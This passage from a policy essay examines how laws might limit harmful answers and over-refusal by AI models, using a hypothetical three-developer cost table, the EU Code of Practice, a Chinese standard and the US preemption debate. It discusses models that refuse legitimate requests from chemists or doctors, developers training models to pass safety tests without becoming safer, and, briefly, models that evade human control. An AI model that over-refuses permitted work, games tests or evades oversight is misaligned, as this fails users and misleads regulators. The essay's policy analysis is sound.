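The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model could therefore refuse fewer than 5 percent of them and still refuse to help most chemists or network defenders. The reference test also has no numerical limit on lost reasoning ability.

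With 300 questions, a model can refuse 15 permitted ones and still pass. A model that would wrongly refuse 7 percent of all such questions passes about one time in ten by luck, while one that would refuse 3 percent fails about one time in fifty. That may be accurate enough for a first check. A regulator who wants to withdraw a product based on the result should use a larger sample.

Developers have to update the question banks at least once a month. This makes it harder to train a model to pass the test, but a model's score can then change because the questions changed.

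Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard. They know what is technically possible, but they also had reason to prefer limits that their own models could meet. The "GB/T" label means that the standard is recommended, but it is also meant to support the official registration of AI services. According to the introduction to the English translation, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

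### Prescribing a method or a result

A method requirement specifies which technique developers must use, such as refusal training on a particular dataset. An outcome requirement specifies a result, such as a model answering no more than 5 percent of a fixed set of harmful requests, and lets developers choose the technique. According to Crowell & Moring, one pending American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, while another, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write standards that include several layers of security. The first is closer to an outcome requirement and the second to a method requirement.

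Soder and Prović write that very specific rules can be out of date before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. An outcome requirement with a published test partly avoids both problems, because the developer knows what its model has to achieve and can still change the method.

The same safety training can reduce capability more in one developer's model than in another's. Suppose developers A, B and C serve 70, 25 and 5 percent of users. A new law allows each model to answer at most 5 percent of harmful requests and requires developers to use the safety training that A invented. A had measured its own capability loss at 1 point, and lawmakers assumed that the others would lose about the same, but B loses 3 points and C loses 9.

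Now suppose the law keeps the limit but no longer requires a particular method. A carries on as before, and B finds a variant that loses it only 2 points. C believes it can reduce its loss to 4 points, but it needs a year to develop the method. Until then, only A's training will get C's model below the limit. For that year, the law could let C's model answer up to 15 percent of harmful requests, and C would lose 1.5 points.

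| Rule | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Average per developer | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's method prescribed | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4.3 | 1.90 |
| Free choice of method, first year | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4.0 | 1.65 |
| Free choice, first year, with an exception for C | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Free choice, from the second year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.40 |

The average user loses only 1.9 points under the prescribed method, but C falls 8 points further behind A and will probably lose some customers. Once C has its own method, the rule puts it only 3 points further behind. A therefore has a commercial reason to recommend its own method to lawmakers, even if every figure it gives them is correct.

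Letting developers choose their own method also has drawbacks. They must pay to search for a better one, and they may train their models to pass the test without making them much safer in use. A test of results also needs constant maintenance, whereas an inspector can check fairly easily whether a company used a prescribed dataset. For some risks, such as a model that evades human control, no test is good enough to base a legal limit on, so a rule may have to prescribe procedures instead, such as outside evaluation before release.

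An outcome requirement must also specify how hard the testers try to break the safeguards. The Code requires safeguards to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and requires developers to consider how they release the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and its developer can't rely on conversation filters or approved-customer lists. The same limit on harmful answers may therefore reduce the capability of an open-weight model far more than that of a model kept on its developer's own servers.

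### One limit or several

The strictest limit is a ban. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For most harms, lawmakers have to choose what level of safety to require, and they can require a higher level for models that could do more damage. Varying the level makes sense if the last few points of safety reduce capability much more than the first ones.

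Laws often sort models by the computation used to train them. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the FRONTIER Act would set its threshold at 10^26. Such thresholds are easy to check, but they become outdated. The Code's drafters assumed that their chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above the EU threshold in July 2025, though one company can own several. The drafters cite estimates that there will be hundreds of such models within a few years.

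Drafters should also separate the capability a model loses from the money a company spends on compliance. A small company's model may lose no more capability than a large company's, even if the paperwork burdens the small company much more. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies report in less detail and ask the AI Office for help with evaluations, which saves them some money without allowing their models to be more dangerous.

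### A ceiling on over-refusal

If a law limits only harmful answers, developers have an incentive to train models that refuse too much. Lawmakers can also limit over-refusal, as the Chinese standard does, but they need to check that a model can meet both limits at once.

Whether a model meets a legal limit can depend heavily on the test questions. All four models that Neuwinger and colleagues trained would have met a 5 percent limit on harmful answers, but they would have far exceeded a 5 percent limit on refusals of OR-Bench requests. All four would also have exceeded a 5 percent limit on refusals of the researchers' own harmless requests, but three would have met a 7 percent limit.

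The questions should therefore come partly from the people a safeguard is most likely to obstruct, such as chemists, doctors and security staff. Drafters might set a separate ceiling for each group, since an average over all users would barely reflect a group that makes up 1 percent of them. Each group then needs enough questions for a reliable result. Testers should also check the quality of the answers, because a model could give vague ones instead of refusing.

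### Exceptions for unusually high costs

A rule that allows exceptions has to define an unusually large capability loss. In the invented case, the law might grant an exception to any developer whose loss is more than twice the median. In the first year, the losses without an exception are 1, 2 and 9 points, so the median is 2 and developer C qualifies. From the second year, C loses 4 points, which is exactly twice the median, so it no longer qualifies.

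This test is simple, but other companies can manipulate it. If B claimed to lose 5 points instead of 2, the median would rise to 5. C's 9 points would no longer be more than twice the median, so C would lose its exception. The regulator should therefore have an independent party check all the figures, including those of companies that haven't asked for an exception. Following the EU's rules for industrial plants, it should also ask whether a company's large loss comes from the model's technical characteristics or from poor work.

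An exception also reduces safety. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to the three models in proportion to each model's number of users, so that 50 go to C's model. With the exception, it answers 15 percent of them instead of 5 percent, which means 5 more harmful answers. But determined attackers will look for the weakest model. If all 1,000 requests go to C's model, it answers 150 instead of 50.

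In return, the regulator could require C to run a conversation filter during the exception or offer the riskiest functions only to approved customers. If C publishes its model's parameters, neither condition would work for long, and C couldn't recall downloaded copies when the year was over, so an exception would be much harder to justify.

### Who measures

Developers have the best access to their models and the strongest interest in the result. A company that opposes a rule can overstate the capability loss by testing a crude method, choosing a benchmark its model does badly on, or spending little time on tuning. A company that already uses the safeguards can understate the loss so that lawmakers require them of its rivals.

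Publishing the figures would discourage some exaggeration. If C tells the regulator that safety training lowers its model's coding score by 9 points, its customers will learn that too. Publication would do less to discourage understatement, because a low figure helps attract customers.

The regulator could build on the outside evaluations that the Code already requires. The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer, and 20 business days is considered appropriate under the Code for most evaluations. Running a few ordinary benchmarks on both versions of the model would add little time. Evaluators who get free access after release may also publish their findings, which the developer can normally delay by no more than 30 business days.

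Far less of the developer's own reporting is public. CSET criticises the Code because it requires companies to publish summaries of their safety reports only under limited conditions. The regulator should require companies to publish the training settings and the model's answers to individual test questions along with their cost figures, so that others can repeat the calculation. It could allow them to withhold dangerous questions and trade secrets.

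Regulators also need staff who can judge the results, because otherwise they have little choice but to accept the figures companies send. The Code's drafters recommended staffing the Commission's AI safety unit with 100 people and offering better pay to attract experts.

### When the figure expires

A cost figure goes out of date quickly. If the extra computation for Anthropic's conversation filters had fallen at a constant rate between the 2025 and 2026 versions, a six-month-old figure would have been about five times too high.

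The Code's deadlines could serve as a template. Developers have to update the safety report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. They reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and the drafters suggested reviewing the Code about every two years. A measurement of lost capability could follow the six-month cycle and expire early if the developer changes the model substantially, if a new attack defeats the safeguard, or if somebody demonstrates a method that reduces capability less.

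Drafters also have to decide what happens if nobody renews the figure. It is usually better for only the exception to lapse, because the developer that wants to keep it holds the data and would have to submit new measurements. If the whole safety limit lapsed, an understaffed regulator could lose the limit by missing a deadline, and developers would have a reason to delay submitting data. The regulator should also review the general limit on a fixed date, in case complying has become more burdensome for everyone.

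### The dispute over a common rule

The main argument for a common rule is that it protects careful companies from rivals that skip safety training, and so prevents the kind of race that *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* describes. But a common rule can't remove the whole penalty. In the invented case, C still falls 3 points further behind A after developing its own method, because it loses more capability in reaching the same level of safety.

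Supporters can also appeal to the precautionary principle, which signatories of the Code recognise, particularly for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. The principle is a good reason to act before a risk is fully understood, but it doesn't make one company's cost figure more representative. Lawmakers who act on limited cost data can limit any harm by not prescribing a method and by setting an early review.

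The American debate is mostly about whether one national law should replace state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes three positions. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, wants states to keep much of their authority because they can try different approaches. He objects to a proposal to block state laws for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, a technology trade association, wants a consistent national standard. He argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses and could lead some services to withdraw. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks Congress should adopt the strongest protections that states have already passed.

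Schruers objects to different rules in different states. A national outcome requirement could meet that objection and still let each developer choose its own method. An advantage of Fiefia's approach is that regulators could gather evidence on costs by comparing how developers comply with different rules. But a developer that sells one model nationwide may build it to the strictest state's standard, and regulators would then learn very little from the comparison.

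Congress seems to be moving towards a compromise. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced on 23 July 2026, would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a new version that would let state laws stand if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

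Others fear that a strict rule would entrench the largest companies, which can spread the expense of lawyers and evaluators over far more customers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that would favour it, which the company denied. The accusation is a good reason to ask who invented a prescribed method and how much capability the inventor's competitors would lose by using it, though it doesn't show that any particular rule is bad.

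Opponents of regulation produce convenient figures as well. The CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars through 2035. About 561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The saving would fall to about 320 billion dollars if the extra tax revenue were half as large, and to about 39 billion if there were none.
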